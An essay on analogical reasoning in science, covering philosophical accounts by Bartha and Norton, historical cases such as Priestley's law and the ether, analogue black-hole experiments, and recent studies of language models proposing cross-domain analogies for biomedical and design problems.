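The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry acknowledges a worry that the model may be too vague or too permissive. I would worry more about permissiveness if the target is obscure, because the less anyone knows about it, the fewer obstacles a critic can find.

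 Norton has a different complaint. However many conditions Bartha adds, someone still has to judge by intuition which features of the source are critical.

### Norton's appeal to facts

Norton thinks it is a mistake to look for general conditions that justify analogical inferences. In his account, a particular fact that covers both domains justifies the inference, and the form of the argument contributes nothing to that justification. He calls this fact the "fact of analogy".

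His first example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear in the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, then grow and merge with the bright part. On Earth, the rising sun lights mountain peaks before the plains in the same way. Galileo concluded that the moon has mountains, and he used how far ahead of the sunlight the peaks lit up to estimate that the tallest was about four miles high. The fact of analogy is that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places. Given this fact, the conclusion follows from geometry, and Galileo could have used any uneven ball beside a lamp instead of the Earth.

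Engineers treat analogies in this factual way too. When hot gas flows through a cooler tube, it loses momentum to the wall through friction, and it also loses heat to the wall. In turbulent flow, eddies carry gas from the middle of the tube to the wall, taking both momentum and heat with them. If the eddies do nearly all the carrying, the two losses should be proportional:

$f/8 = St$

Here $f$, the friction factor, measures the loss of momentum, and $St$, the Stanton number, measures the loss of heat. Engineers call this the Reynolds analogy. It is useful because friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer. Engineers tested the equation instead of weighing up likenesses and differences, and found that it holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow. The failure in smooth flow is expected, because the mechanism depends on eddies to carry momentum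 and heat, and smooth flow has none.

Physicists have compared an atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid. The comparison gave good predictions of how large a nucleus can grow before it splits, but poor predictions of the energies of its excited states. A list of similarities between nuclei and drops would not have shown which predictions would be good.

In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Bartha (2020) replies that scientists often don't know the fact of analogy when they need to decide whether an idea is worth pursuing. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought that atoms might give off light at particular frequencies for the same reason that a tuning fork gives off particular notes, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. The idea failed, and quantum theory later explained the frequencies differently. But it was sensible to test, even without independent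 evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, because the physicists were trying to find out whether they do.

Bartha and Norton disagree less than they appear to. Bartha agrees that there is no universal rule, and that nearly every successful analogy turns out to rest on a fact of analogy. His conditions help researchers decide whether to investigate an analogy, and the investigation then has to establish Norton's fact. An analogy that has met only Bartha's conditions is worth some laboratory time, but there is not yet enough reason to believe it.

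### Mechanism, form and surface

What an analogy can support depends largely on whether the two domains share a mechanism, a form or only a surface similarity.

| Resemblance | Example | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | Morphine and meperidine | Predictions about causes and the effects of intervening | Whether other causes in the target interfere |
| Shared form | Current in a wire and water in a pipe | Borrowing equations, methods and software | What causes the behaviour, and anything the equations omit |
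| Surface similarity | Dark patches on the moon and seas on Earth | A guess to check | Almost everything else |

In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann was testing meperidine, a synthetic compound with a structure similar to morphine's. The drug made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and eventually people showed that it was an effective painkiller. Pharmacologists later discovered that both drugs act on the same receptors in the nervous system. This shared mechanism supports the further prediction that a drug that blocks those receptors will counteract both painkillers. The mechanism made Schaumann's guess correct, but he didn't know about it and needed the animal tests to find out whether he was right.

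Two systems share a form when the same mathematics describes them. For a current $i$ in a wire with resistance $R$, the voltage difference is $\Delta v = iR$. For an ideal fluid flowing at a rate $\dot{V}$ through a pipe with resistance $k$, the pressure difference is $\Delta p = \dot{V}k$. Someone who knows how current divides between two branches of a circuit can therefore calculate how water divides between two pipes. But water pours out of a cut pipe, whereas current stops in a cut wire. The equations don't cover cuts, and the causes are different, so the analogy can't reliably predict what a cut will do.

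Shared form can also be almost worthless as evidence that what is true in one field will be true in another. "Has the same colour as" for swans and "is the same length as" for line segments obey the same logical rules. For example, if one swan matches a second in colour and the second matches a third, the first matches the third, and the same holds for the lengths of line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect line segments of the same length to do so.

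The philosopher Mark Steiner disputes that form alone is a poor guide, arguing that physicists in the early twentieth century made discoveries by following mathematical analogies with no known physical basis. For example, Erwin Schrödinger guessed the form of an equation for fast-moving quantum particles this way. Bartha suggests that at least one step in such cases had a physical basis. Doreen Fraser offers a counterexample, in which methods passed between the physics of heat and the physics of particles despite large physical differences. These cases show that form can suggest excellent guesses. They are weaker evidence that a typical formal analogy will succeed, because historians are more likely to write about the successes. Physicists could also check the results by experiment.

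Surface similarity is usually the weakest of the three. Galileo's dark patches contain no water, and the lines that astronomers once saw on Mars were not canals. Surface similarity can still be informative when there is reason to suspect a common cause. Archaeologists found marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots in Peru. Potters there today use similar marks to show who owns each pot in a shared kiln, so the ancient marks probably had the same purpose. The marks could be similar because potters in the region passed down their craft.

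An analogy can also persuade without predicting anything. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) cites Hesse's example of comparing a state and its citizens to a father and his child. The comparison might convince someone that citizens owe the state obedience, but it doesn't help us predict how states behave.

### A law of electricity and a medium for light

In the 1760s the chemist Joseph Priestley used gravity to argue for a law of electricity. A hollow charged sphere exerts no electrical force on a charged object inside it. Isaac Newton had shown that a hollow shell of matter exerts no gravitational force on an object inside it, because gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Priestley inferred that electrical force does too.

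The connection in the source is a proof. From any point inside the shell, picture two narrow cones that open in opposite directions. Each cuts a patch out of the shell, and a patch at distance $r$ has an area proportional to $r^2$. If the force from each bit of the shell weakens as $1/r^n$, the pull of the whole patch is proportional to

$r^2 \times \frac{1}{r^n} = r^{2-n}$

When $n = 2$, the distance drops out and the forces from the two patches cancel exactly. If $n$ were 3, the nearer patch would exert a stronger force. The argument doesn't depend on what causes the force or whether it attracts or repels.

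Priestley's analogy between gravity and electricity, one of the best-known successful analogies, relied on a shared form rather than a shared mechanism. It worked because his conclusion was about form, specifically how the force varies with distance. If he had also inferred that charges always attract, as masses do, he would have been wrong. He also had evidence from electricity itself, the observation that there was no force inside the charged sphere. Even so, the analogy only made the law a serious candidate, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb measured the force directly in 1785.

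The expectation that light needs a medium went beyond what the form could support. Sound and light both reflect, bend around obstacles and interfere with themselves, and both obey the wave equation

$\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial t^2} = c^2 \nabla^2 u$

where $u$ is the size of the disturbance at each point, $c$ is the speed of the wave, and $\nabla^2 u$ measures how much $u$ at a point differs from its surroundings. For sound, $u$ can be the change in air pressure, and $c$ depends on how stiff and dense the air is. For light, $u$ is the strength of an electric or magnetic field. The equation is the same either way, and it has no term for a medium. It therefore supports predictions about interference, but not the claim that something must be there to vibrate.

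By analogy with sound, physicists supposed that a substance called the ether filled space and carried light. The analogy had the causal connection that Hesse asked for, because every wave they understood had a medium that caused it. Light crosses a vacuum and sound doesn't, which was a warning sign, but a defender could reply that air pumps don't remove ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's movement through the ether and found no sign of it, and Einstein's theory of relativity later made the ether unnecessary. As Norton points out, advice to beware of weak analogies would not have helped, since this one looked strong until physicists learned more about light.

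### A drug implant and a leaking tank

A recent proposal from a language model shows how to break an analogy into its parts. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, prompted models to find problems in other fields with the same relations as a given research problem, and then to search those fields for solutions. For a problem about implants that release a cancer drug, a model suggested a leaking underground storage tank as an analogy. It paired the implant with the tank, the drug with the contaminant, and healthy tissue with protected water supplies. It noted that in both cases a fixed source releases a substance into an uneven material, where the substance spreads out and various pathways carry it away. It proposed borrowing MODFLOW and MT3DMS, two programs that simulate the movement of groundwater and of chemicals dissolved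 in it. This idea was not among the four that Shen and colleagues implemented.

The mapping sounds convincing, but so far it is only a set of matching descriptions. To find out whether the mechanisms match, we need the equation behind the software, called the advection-dispersion equation. In a simple version,

$R\frac{\partial C}{\partial t} = \nabla \cdot (D \nabla C) - \nabla \cdot (\mathbf{v}C) - kC + s$

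where $C$ is the concentration of the dissolved substance at a given place and time. The left side is how fast the concentration changes, multiplied by a factor $R$ that allows for some of the substance sticking to solid material. On the right are the spreading of the substance, its movement with a fluid that flows at velocity $\mathbf{v}$, its breakdown at a rate $k$, and its release from the source, $s$.

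| Part of the equation | Groundwater | Tissue | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The equation as a whole | Accounts for all the contaminant | Accounts for all the drug | Conservation of mass |
| Spreading, $\nabla \cdot (D \nabla C)$ | Diffusion, plus mixing as water takes different paths around grains | Mainly diffusion between cells | Fick's law: a substance diffuses from high to low concentration, in proportion to the gradient |
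| Flow, $-\nabla \cdot (\mathbf{v}C)$ | Water moves through soil or rock | Fluid seeps between cells | Darcy's law: flow through a porous material is proportional to the pressure gradient |
| Sticking, $R$ | Contaminant sticks to grains | Drug binds to proteins and fibres | At low concentrations, the amount bound is proportional to the amount dissolved |
| Breakdown, $-kC$ | Chemical reactions and microbes | Enzymes | At low concentrations, a constant fraction breaks down each second |
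| Release, $s$ | Leak from the tank | Release from the implant | No general law; it has to be measured |

Diffusion and fluid flow have the same mechanisms in tissue as in the ground, which makes the resemblance much better than a likeness in words. Molecules diffuse in tissue for the same reason that they diffuse in groundwater, and fluid seeps through both tissue and the ground because pressure pushes it past solid obstacles.

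The match is weaker for $D$. In groundwater, most of the spreading usually comes from water taking different paths, so $D$ grows with the speed of the flow. In tissue, the fluid generally moves so slowly that diffusion dominates, and $D$ hardly depends on the flow. A researcher could borrow the spreading term for tissue, but not the groundwater formula for $D$.

Tissue also contains blood vessels, which carry the drug away everywhere. Groundwater has no close equivalent, since wells and streams remove water only at particular places. If the blood contains little of the drug, this loss is proportional to $C$, so the equation needs no new term, only a larger $k$. The equation could then fit the measurements perfectly even if the explanation for $k$ was wrong. A researcher who attributed $k$ to enzymes might try to make the drug spread further by blocking them, which would do little if most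 of the drug was leaving in the blood.

Active uptake is a more serious break. Some cells pull drugs in with transporter proteins, and each cell has a limited number of these. The rate of loss is then roughly

$\frac{V C}{K + C}$

where $V$ is the fastest rate the transporters can manage and $K$ is the concentration at which they work at half that rate. When $C$ is far below $K$, this is close to $(V/K)C$, which looks just like breakdown. When $C$ is far above $K$, the transporters are full and the loss stays near $V$ however much drug there is.

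This difference leads to a test. Suppose a flat implant releases the drug at a steady rate into tissue where the flow is negligible, and we wait until the concentrations stop changing. The left side of the equation is then zero, so the sticking factor $R$ no longer matters. In the borrowed equation, the concentration at a distance $x$ from the implant is

$C(x) = C_0 e^{-x/L}$, with $L = \sqrt{D/k}$

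where $C_0$ is the concentration at the implant's surface. With illustrative values of $D = 10^{-10}$ square metres per second and $k = 10^{-4}$ per second, $L$ is 1 millimetre. Doubling the rate of release should double the concentration everywhere. If the drug works only above some fixed concentration, each doubling pushes the edge of the treated region out by $L \ln 2$, or about 0.7 millimetres.

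If full transporters cause the loss instead, the same calculation gives a different answer:

| After doubling the release rate | Borrowed equation | Full transporters |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration at the implant's surface | Doubles | Quadruples |
| Distance the drug reaches | Grows by about 0.7 mm | Roughly doubles |

A researcher could therefore measure the drug concentration at the implant's surface at two release rates, one twice the other. If the concentration much more than doubles at the higher rate, the borrowed equation is wrong for this tissue. Testing a single release rate would be much weaker, because adjusting $k$ could hide a good deal of the error. The test would be worth running before anyone used the software to choose a dose, since the equation could badly underestimate how much drug builds up near the implant.

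A result close to double would rule out full transporters at those doses, but it would not prove that the mechanisms match, because enzymes and blood vessels both remove the drug in proportion to its concentration. To tell the two apart, the researcher would have to intervene, for example by blocking the enzyme and seeing whether $k$ falls.

If the test reveals active uptake, the analogy may still be useful. Microbes that consume a contaminant can also reach a maximum rate, and groundwater modellers represent this with a term of the same mathematical form. The researcher could keep most of the method and replace $kC$ with that term.

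### Black holes in the laboratory

Researchers can measure a drug in tissue, but the targets of some analogies can't be measured directly. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off faint radiation, which nobody has detected. For a black hole with the mass of the sun, the radiation's temperature would be less than a millionth of a degree above absolute zero, so the microwave radiation that fills space would hide it.

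The physicist William Unruh suggested studying a similar system instead. *Hawking for everyone* (2024) describes how he imagined a fish screaming as it goes over a waterfall. Below a certain point, the water falls faster than sound can travel up through it, so a scream from there never gets out. Physicists call a fluid system with such a point of no return a "dumb hole", where "dumb" means mute.

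The resemblance is mathematical as well as pictorial. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2018) compares the two descriptions. In the fluid, the behaviour of sound depends on $c^2 - v^2$, where $c$ is the speed of sound and $v$ the speed of the fluid. Around a black hole, the corresponding quantity is $c^2 - 2GM/r$, where $c$ is now the speed of light, $G$ the gravitational constant, $M$ the black hole's mass and $r$ the distance from its centre. Each quantity reaches zero at the point of no return. Hawking's calculation also applies to the fluid, which should give off phonons, the smallest units of sound, just as a black hole would give off light.

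In 2016 the physicist Jeff Steinhauer reported seeing this effect in a Bose-Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave as a single quantum object. He measured a quantum link between pairs of phonons on opposite sides of the point of no return, which nobody could do with a real black hole. *Resonant analogue configurations in atomic condensates* (2024) reports that later measurements matched the predicted temperature and showed that the emission was steady.

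Philosophers disagree about whether such results are evidence about black holes. An ordinary analogy is hard to count as evidence because it uses only facts that people already know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that an analogy might instead justify giving a new hypothesis a higher starting probability. A laboratory experiment avoids this problem because its result is new.

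*Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* (Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg, 2017) argues that experiments on several different kinds of dumb hole could confirm that black holes radiate. The argument addresses a well-known weakness in Hawking's calculation, which traces the radiation back to wavelengths so short that known theories probably fail. Fluids have a similar problem, because the equations for a smooth fluid fail at the scale of atoms. If very different fluids all produce the radiation anyway, it probably doesn't depend on small-scale details. Theoretical calculations suggest, under certain assumptions, that the same is true of black holes.

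Crowther and colleagues reply that this assumes what it is supposed to show. The experiments can confirm that anything our current theory of black holes describes accurately will radiate. But no experiment on a fluid can show whether the theory describes real black holes accurately. They contrast this with a pendulum and an electrical circuit that obey the same equation. Physicists can use one to learn about the other because they have checked the equation on both.

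Dardashti and his colleagues, joined by Stephan Hartmann, restated their argument in terms of probability in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016). Let $M$ be the claim that the theory describes black holes, and $X$ the claim that the effect is universal, meaning that it doesn't depend on small-scale details. Then

$P(M) = P(M|X)\,P(X) + P(M|\text{not } X)\,(1 - P(X))$

Suppose someone thinks $M$ has a probability of 0.9 if $X$ is true and 0.3 if $X$ is false. If experiments raise the probability of $X$ from 0.5 to 0.9, the probability of $M$ rises from 0.60 to 0.84. More experiments could never raise the probability of $M$ above 0.9, and *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* likewise finds that even a huge range of them would not be conclusive. If someone thinks $M$ is equally probable whether or not $X$ is true, the experiments don't change the probability of $M$ at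 all.

The disagreement is about whether the universality of the effect in fluids has any bearing on black holes. Crowther and colleagues object to assuming that it has even a probabilistic bearing. They compare it to a dispute over whether China's population as a whole is conscious. Someone who thinks consciousness depends only on how a system is organised might count every conscious human as further evidence. A sceptic would say that looking at more humans doesn't address the question.

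The charge of circularity seems too strong against the probabilistic version of the argument, because all reasoning from evidence starts from some assumption about what the evidence bears on. But the sceptics are right that the experiments only make it less likely that small-scale details would prevent the radiation, and don't show that the rest of the theory applies to black holes. Some researchers take a middle position. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) argues that dumb holes provide limited but not negligible evidence, and *The Infra-Red Road to Quantum Gravity* (2025) says their purpose is to test how robust the theory's predictions are.

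How much an experiment on a fluid can show also depends on what else is known about the target. Physicists use similar experiments to study how the expansion of the early universe could have created particles. According to *Cosmological production of dark matter in the Universe and in the laboratory* (2026), many astronomical observations support the theory in that case, unlike in the case of Hawking radiation. If so, the same kind of experiment is better evidence about the early universe than about black holes. Crowther and colleagues are less sure, because at least one rival account of the early universe predicts the same observations without the theory.

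## What happened when models' cross-domain proposals were tried

Hawking radiation is an extreme case because nobody can measure the target of the analogy. Most problems people bring to language models are easier to check. If a model suggests describing cells the way economists describe consumers, somebody can write a program that does this and compare its predictions with real cells.

Shen and colleagues tested four proposals, but not their analogy between a drug implant and a leaking storage tank. They also compared their method of getting ideas from a model with two simpler methods.

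### Searching by analogy

Their method takes two requests to a language model:

1. Extraction: the model lists the objects in a research problem and the relations between them. It then picks another field, pairs each object with a counterpart there, and states which relations the two fields share. The instructions tell it to pair objects by what they do, so "delivers payload" is a good reason for a pairing and "is liquid" is not.
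2. Search: the model receives the problem and the analogy, and looks for a published method in the other field that works on the paired objects.

One problem was to predict how a population of T cells, a kind of immune cell, recognises threats. The model compared the cells to sensors in a computer security system and their receptors to the signatures that identify malicious software. It then proposed PAYL, a program that spots unusual network traffic from how often each byte value occurs.

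The first of the simpler methods, the cross-domain baseline, also takes two requests, but the model names other fields and then searches them without working out an analogy. For the T cells, the model chose ecology and proposed using a theory of how common different species become. That seems at least as promising as the security program, since T cells multiply and die as animals do. The second, the no-domain baseline, consists only of asking the model for solutions.

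Shen and colleagues tried all three methods on 50 biomedical problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The problems came from papers that had borrowed an idea from another field, and the researchers had a model rewrite each problem to remove hints about which field the idea came from.

To measure variety, they used the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different items a set contains. It starts from a table of how similar each of the $n$ items is to every other. Dividing the table by $n$ and finding its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ gives the score:

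$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$

Ten identical proposals score 1, and ten with nothing in common score 10. Five copies each of two unrelated proposals score 2.

| | No-domain | Cross-domain | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields used in 150 proposals | 7 | 8 | 28 |
| Vendi score of the proposals | 5.8 | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Novel proposals (Claude, GPT, Gemini) | 2%, 9%, 9% | 22%, 27%, 38% | 50%, 59%, 69% |
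| Applicability of the analogy, out of 10 (same order) | 8.8, 8.8, 8.1 | 8.7, 8.7, 8.5 | 7.2, 8.0, 6.9 |

The first two rows pool the three models, but the models differed greatly. In 50 proposals, Gemini drew on about 15 fields with the analogy method and 3 with the cross-domain baseline. GPT-5.2 drew on 4.5 with the analogy method and 3.6 with the baseline, so for that model the analogy method added much more variety to the proposals than to the fields they came from.

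"Novel" here means only that Claude Sonnet 4.5, after reading up to ten related papers, judged that nobody had applied the method to that biomedical problem. A method can be untried because it is useless. The judgments are also rough. On 98 ideas in language research that experts had rated, the model's yes-or-no judgments agreed with the experts' average rating 63% of the time, although two experts agreed with each other only 57% of the time.

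Four biomedical AI researchers then compared 50 pairs of proposals, each with one from the analogy method and one from the cross-domain baseline. Two researchers judged each pair. They called the analogy-based proposal more novel in 78% of their judgments. They called it a reasonable approach in 67%, compared with 86% for the baseline's proposal.

The 67% is less reliable than it looks. The researchers roughly agreed on which proposal was more novel (Cohen's kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but they hardly agreed on whether the one based on a far analogy was reasonable (0.16). They were also reading short descriptions, and an idea that reads well can disappoint when someone tries it.

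The applicability scores, which also came from Claude, fell as well. But Claude gave the analogies in the original papers an average of 7.4, about the same as the analogy method and well below the simpler methods, even though the papers' analogies had led to published solutions. Either good analogies between distant fields tend to look less applicable than they are, or Claude is poor at judging applicability, so a low score is weak grounds for rejecting a proposal.

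### Four biomedical trials

Shen and colleagues switched to Perplexity Deep Research for the search step of the trials because the other models had sometimes invented sources and code. A coding agent, Claude Code, then wrote the programs with little human help. Every trial used data that other researchers had already collected, with no new laboratory experiments.

| Problem (target) | Source | Method borrowed | Resemblance |
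|---|---|---|---|
| How single cells respond to a chemical | Consumers and economic policy | Finite mixture model | Shared form |
| Which cells are signalling to each other | Radio reception | Signal-to-noise ratio | Shared form |
| How one side of the brain affects the other | Traffic in communication networks | PCMCI, a test for causal links | Shared form |
| What a short chain of DNA or RNA will do | Chess | Piece-square tables | Shared form, partly surface similarity |

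The classification is not the researchers' own. It follows from asking what makes each method work in its new setting.

#### Cells as consumers

Existing programs for the first problem tend to predict the average response, which can be wrong for every cell. For example, if a chemical makes half the cells raise a gene's activity by 2 units and the other half lower it by 2, the average response is no change.

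The model pointed out that consumers also respond differently to the same change in monetary policy, and that the total hides this. It proposed a finite mixture model, which describes a population as several hidden groups:

$p(x) = \sum_k \pi_k N(x; \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$

Here $p(x)$ is how common the response $x$ is, $\pi_k$ is the share of the population in group $k$, and $N$ is a bell curve with centre $\mu_k$ and spread $\Sigma_k$. The example above needs two groups, centred on 2 and −2.

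| | Error in the distribution (lower is better) | Match to the average change (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Published program | 1.65 | 0.47 |
| Mixture model alone | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| The two combined | 0.13 | 0.45 |

Combining the mixture model with the published program produced the fall from 1.65 to 0.13, which Shen and colleagues describe as a nearly 13-fold improvement. The combination takes its averages from the published program and moves the mixture model's groups to fit them. The mixture model alone predicted average effects poorly. These results come from one of the benchmark's six data sets.

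It is hard to say how much credit economics deserves for this. If the published program predicts too little variation between cells, almost any sensible way of adding variation should reduce the error. A useful comparison would have been to add the variation among the training cells to each prediction, without a mixture model. Mixture models are also not specific to economics. The statistician Karl Pearson fitted one to crab measurements in 1894. They work for households and cells because both populations contain groups, whatever causes those groups.

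#### Cells as radios

A cell can signal to another by releasing a molecule, called a ligand, that binds to a receptor on the second cell. Most methods guess which signals are active by checking whether one cell makes the ligand and the other makes the receptor. The model compared an active signal to a radio transmission that rises above background noise. The program it led to measures the activity of the proteins that the ligand should switch on, and compares this with the same measurement in shuffled data:

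$z = \frac{\text{observed activity} - \text{average activity in shuffled data}}{\text{standard deviation in shuffled data}}$

It then combines the result with the usual check for ligand and receptor. In a benchmark against 14 other methods, it had the best score for ranking true signals above false ones, at 0.248, where 1 is perfect. It was competitive on a second measure but not the best.

Comparing a measurement with shuffled data is standard statistics and would work for anything with a signal and some noise. The program also relies on databases that link each ligand to the proteins it affects. These databases describe real mechanisms in cells that have no counterpart in radio. The idea of looking at those proteins didn't come from radio either. The question given to the model already included the criticism that existing methods ignore what happens inside the receiving cell.

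#### Brains as networks

In the third trial, the data were recordings from the left and right sides of mouse brains. Activity on each side depends so strongly on its own recent past that the influence of the other side is hard to see. The model compared this with two communication networks whose local traffic hides the weak effect of each on the other. It proposed PCMCI, which looks for whatever influence is left after allowing for the past. In its simplest form the idea is

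$R_t = aR_{t-1} + bL_{t-1} + \text{noise}$

where $R_t$ and $L_t$ are the activity on the right and left at time $t$. If $b$ is reliably different from zero, the left side's past helps to predict the right side even after allowing for the right side's own past.

PCMCI found a link between the two sides in all 18 recording sessions. Its estimates of the link's strength agreed with those from the original study's method, with a correlation of 0.73. Both sets of estimates predicted the mice's decisions after a disturbance to the brain about equally well, with correlations of 0.335 for PCMCI and 0.317 for the original, so the trial did not show an improvement on the existing method. The 95% confidence interval for each correlation ran from just below zero to over 0.6, so the data do not firmly establish that either method predicts the decisions.

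PCMCI also has little to do with communication networks, and its developers worked mainly on climate data. The search found a suitable tool, but outside the field the analogy suggested.

#### Chains as chessboards

Oligonucleotides are short chains of DNA or RNA units, and some are used as drugs. The effect of a unit depends on where in the chain it sits, much as a knight is worth more in the middle of a chessboard than in a corner. Chess programs store such values in piece-square tables, with one number for each piece on each square. Many keep one table for the opening and another for the endgame, and blend them:

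$\text{value} = w \times \text{opening value} + (1 - w) \times \text{endgame value}$

As the game goes on, $w$ falls from 1 to 0. In the chain version, the weight depends instead on how close a unit is to the end of the chain.

The table is a good match because in both cases the same element has different effects in different places. Although the arithmetic of the blending carried over, the blending is not a good match, because nothing in the chain corresponds to the progress of a game. The stage of a chess game is a property of the whole board, separate from the square a piece stands on, whereas closeness to the end of a chain is just another measure of position.

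Shen and colleagues used the six smallest of the benchmark's 12 data sets and split each into training and test data in two ways, giving 12 comparisons. The chess-inspired features beat the benchmark's own linear model in 11 of them. A version that added counts of short runs of units beat the best published program in three comparisons, tied in one and lost in eight. Its biggest lead, 0.79 to 0.73, was smaller than the reported uncertainty in the published program's score.

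### One chosen proposal per problem

All four trials borrowed a method from another field, and a shared form between two problems is enough for a method to transfer. None carried over a claim about how the target works, such as a prediction that cells with larger energy reserves respond less to a drug because richer households respond less to a tax. So the trials are some evidence that models can find useful tools in other fields, but almost no evidence about whether their candidate inferences are true.

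These results are hard to interpret, even as evidence about tools. Shen and colleagues say they implemented "one promising solution per problem". They report no failed attempts in the main text or the appendix, and do not say how many proposals they considered or whether they ran any of the others.

This matters a great deal. If a fraction $p$ of proposals work and someone tries $k$ of them, the chance that at least one works is

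$1 - (1 - p)^k$

With $p = 0.1$ and $k = 20$, the chance of at least one success on a given problem is 88%, and the chance of a success on all four problems is about 60%. Four successes out of four would then be unsurprising even though nine proposals in ten fail. If the researchers picked one proposal per problem before running anything, the same record would be much more impressive, though whoever picked the proposals would deserve some of the credit.

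The researchers also ran no control that isolated the effect of the analogy. They compared each program with published ones, but not with programs built from the simpler methods' proposals. To find out whether the analogy helped, someone could run the no-domain prompt on the same four questions, choose a proposal in the same way, and have the same agent implement it. A second control could give the search step an analogy that belongs to a different problem. If mixture models still turned up, the analogy with consumers wasn't needed to produce them. I suspect the same methods would turn up for the first three problems, since a statistician might well suggest them without any analogy. I would be more surprised if piece-square tables did.

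The questions also made the models' task easier. In the one about oligonucleotides, the model was told that activity depends on short patterns and their exact positions, and was asked how to represent both. Once someone has described a gap that precisely, filling it is mostly search. The method costs about two cents per problem, so it may be well worth using for this. But the trials did not test the harder task of noticing that two fields face the same difficulty.

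### How widely models look

An easy search for analogies is less useful if it keeps producing similar ones. In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, a team led by a different Shen (Shen, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models for ten analogies each for hundreds of sentences, stories and metaphors. When the team grouped the analogies by subject, each set of ten fell into about two groups on average, even when the prompt asked for variety. The most varied model, Grok 4.5, averaged 3.5. For a sentence that began "Don't judge a person", models repeatedly used books and quiet rivers.

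The detailed results for five small open models are slightly better. Their analogies fell into about two groups when the prompt was plain and about three when it asked them to be creative and diverse. The printed prompt asks for a single analogy, so the ten answers seem to have come from separate requests. A person who answered the same question ten times with no memory of earlier answers would probably repeat themselves too. Asking for ten analogies at once, or showing the model what it has already proposed, might reduce the repetition.

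Asking a second model may help less than hoped, because different models' outputs can overlap. In one comparison, where higher scores mean more overlap, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.72.

More variety usually meant somewhat lower quality, as rated from 1 to 5 by another model, GPT-4o-mini. For the small model Phi-4-mini, the setting with the most variety lowered the average rating from 4.28 to 3.80. But a different setting raised Mistral 7B's diversity score from 0.33 to 0.53 and lowered its quality rating only from 4.32 to 4.21. None of these tasks was a research problem, so the results may not carry over to science, but the pattern resembles the trade-off between novelty and reasonableness in the biomedical study.

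Models do better when they are given the candidates. In *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test from ideas that scientists had borrowed from work on other topics. For example, the first paper on diffusion models, which many image generators use, drew on the physics of systems out of equilibrium. A language model screened citations between papers on different topics and kept those where one paper used the other's idea by analogy. It discarded about 91%, mostly because the citation was only background.

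The test has 1,300 problems from 26 fields. For each problem, a system ranks 151 papers, only one of which counts as correct. Random ranking would put that paper in the top ten about 7% of the time. The best existing search programs, which mostly compare texts by similarity, put it there 26% of the time, and a language model that read the candidates did so 81% of the time.

This is encouraging evidence that the model can recognise a good source, but it may have read about many of the connections in training, because the papers that did the borrowing appeared between 2010 and 2025. A language model also decided which papers counted as correct, though its decisions agreed well with a human annotator's.

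### Random sources and product ideas

If models return to the same few subjects when left to choose, one remedy is to assign them a subject. Liu and colleagues, who had suggested that models might reach distant concepts without being prompted, tried this with product design. They gave 140 people and seven models ten everyday products, such as a backpack or a car. Some had to improve the product by borrowing from a random source, such as a cactus, a pickle or a hospital, while others had to find an unmet need and address it. A model then rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and about 1,000 other people rated them from 1 to 5.

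Random sources raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93. The models' ideas were more original than people's to begin with, and random sources gave them no overall gain. But the two models with the highest ratings, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.12 points on the more distant half of the pairings and 0.24 points on the most distant tenth.

People and models also borrowed different things. Inspired by a pickle, many people proposed a car with bumpy green paint, while a model proposed paint containing tiny capsules of brine that would seal scratches. People borrowed the cactus's thorns to deter thieves, and a model borrowed its ability to collect water. One of the researchers graded all 1,400 borrowed ideas by hand on a scale from appearance to structure and function. The models' ideas were mostly near the structure and function end, and people's were mostly near the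 appearance end. Among people's ideas, those that borrowed more structure were also rated more useful.

The models' borrowing of function counts in their favour, because a system that only matches surface features would be expected to do the opposite. The difference between the models and the people doesn't seem to be entirely due to people making less effort. When the researchers told several models to answer like a lazy person, the ideas became shorter but still borrowed function. The models did suggest ideas based on appearance, such as green cars, when told to answer like an artist who notices appearances.

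But a borrowed function can still fail. The cactus-inspired backpack is meant to condense drinking water from the air as its owner walks. Some cacti collect water by catching fog droplets on their spines, but those droplets are already liquid. Condensing a litre of water from vapour releases about 2.4 million joules of heat, or roughly 85 watts for eight hours. The backpack would have to shed that heat while staying colder than the surrounding air, even though it sits against a warm back. Nobody built any of the products, and the raters were members of the public who judged short descriptions, so the experiment is better evidence of which ideas appeal to people than of which would work.

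### A geometry problem and number theory

The clearest success for a transfer between fields comes from mathematics, where a proof can settle whether a claim is true. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its unreleased models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly 1 unit apart. Erdős showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than $n$ such pairs, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better.

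The model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for some fixed $\delta$ above zero, which the conjecture rules out. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. Since $2^{0.014}$ is about 1.01, the number of pairs per point grows by roughly one per cent each time the number of points doubles. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* attributes the one per cent figure to Sawin.

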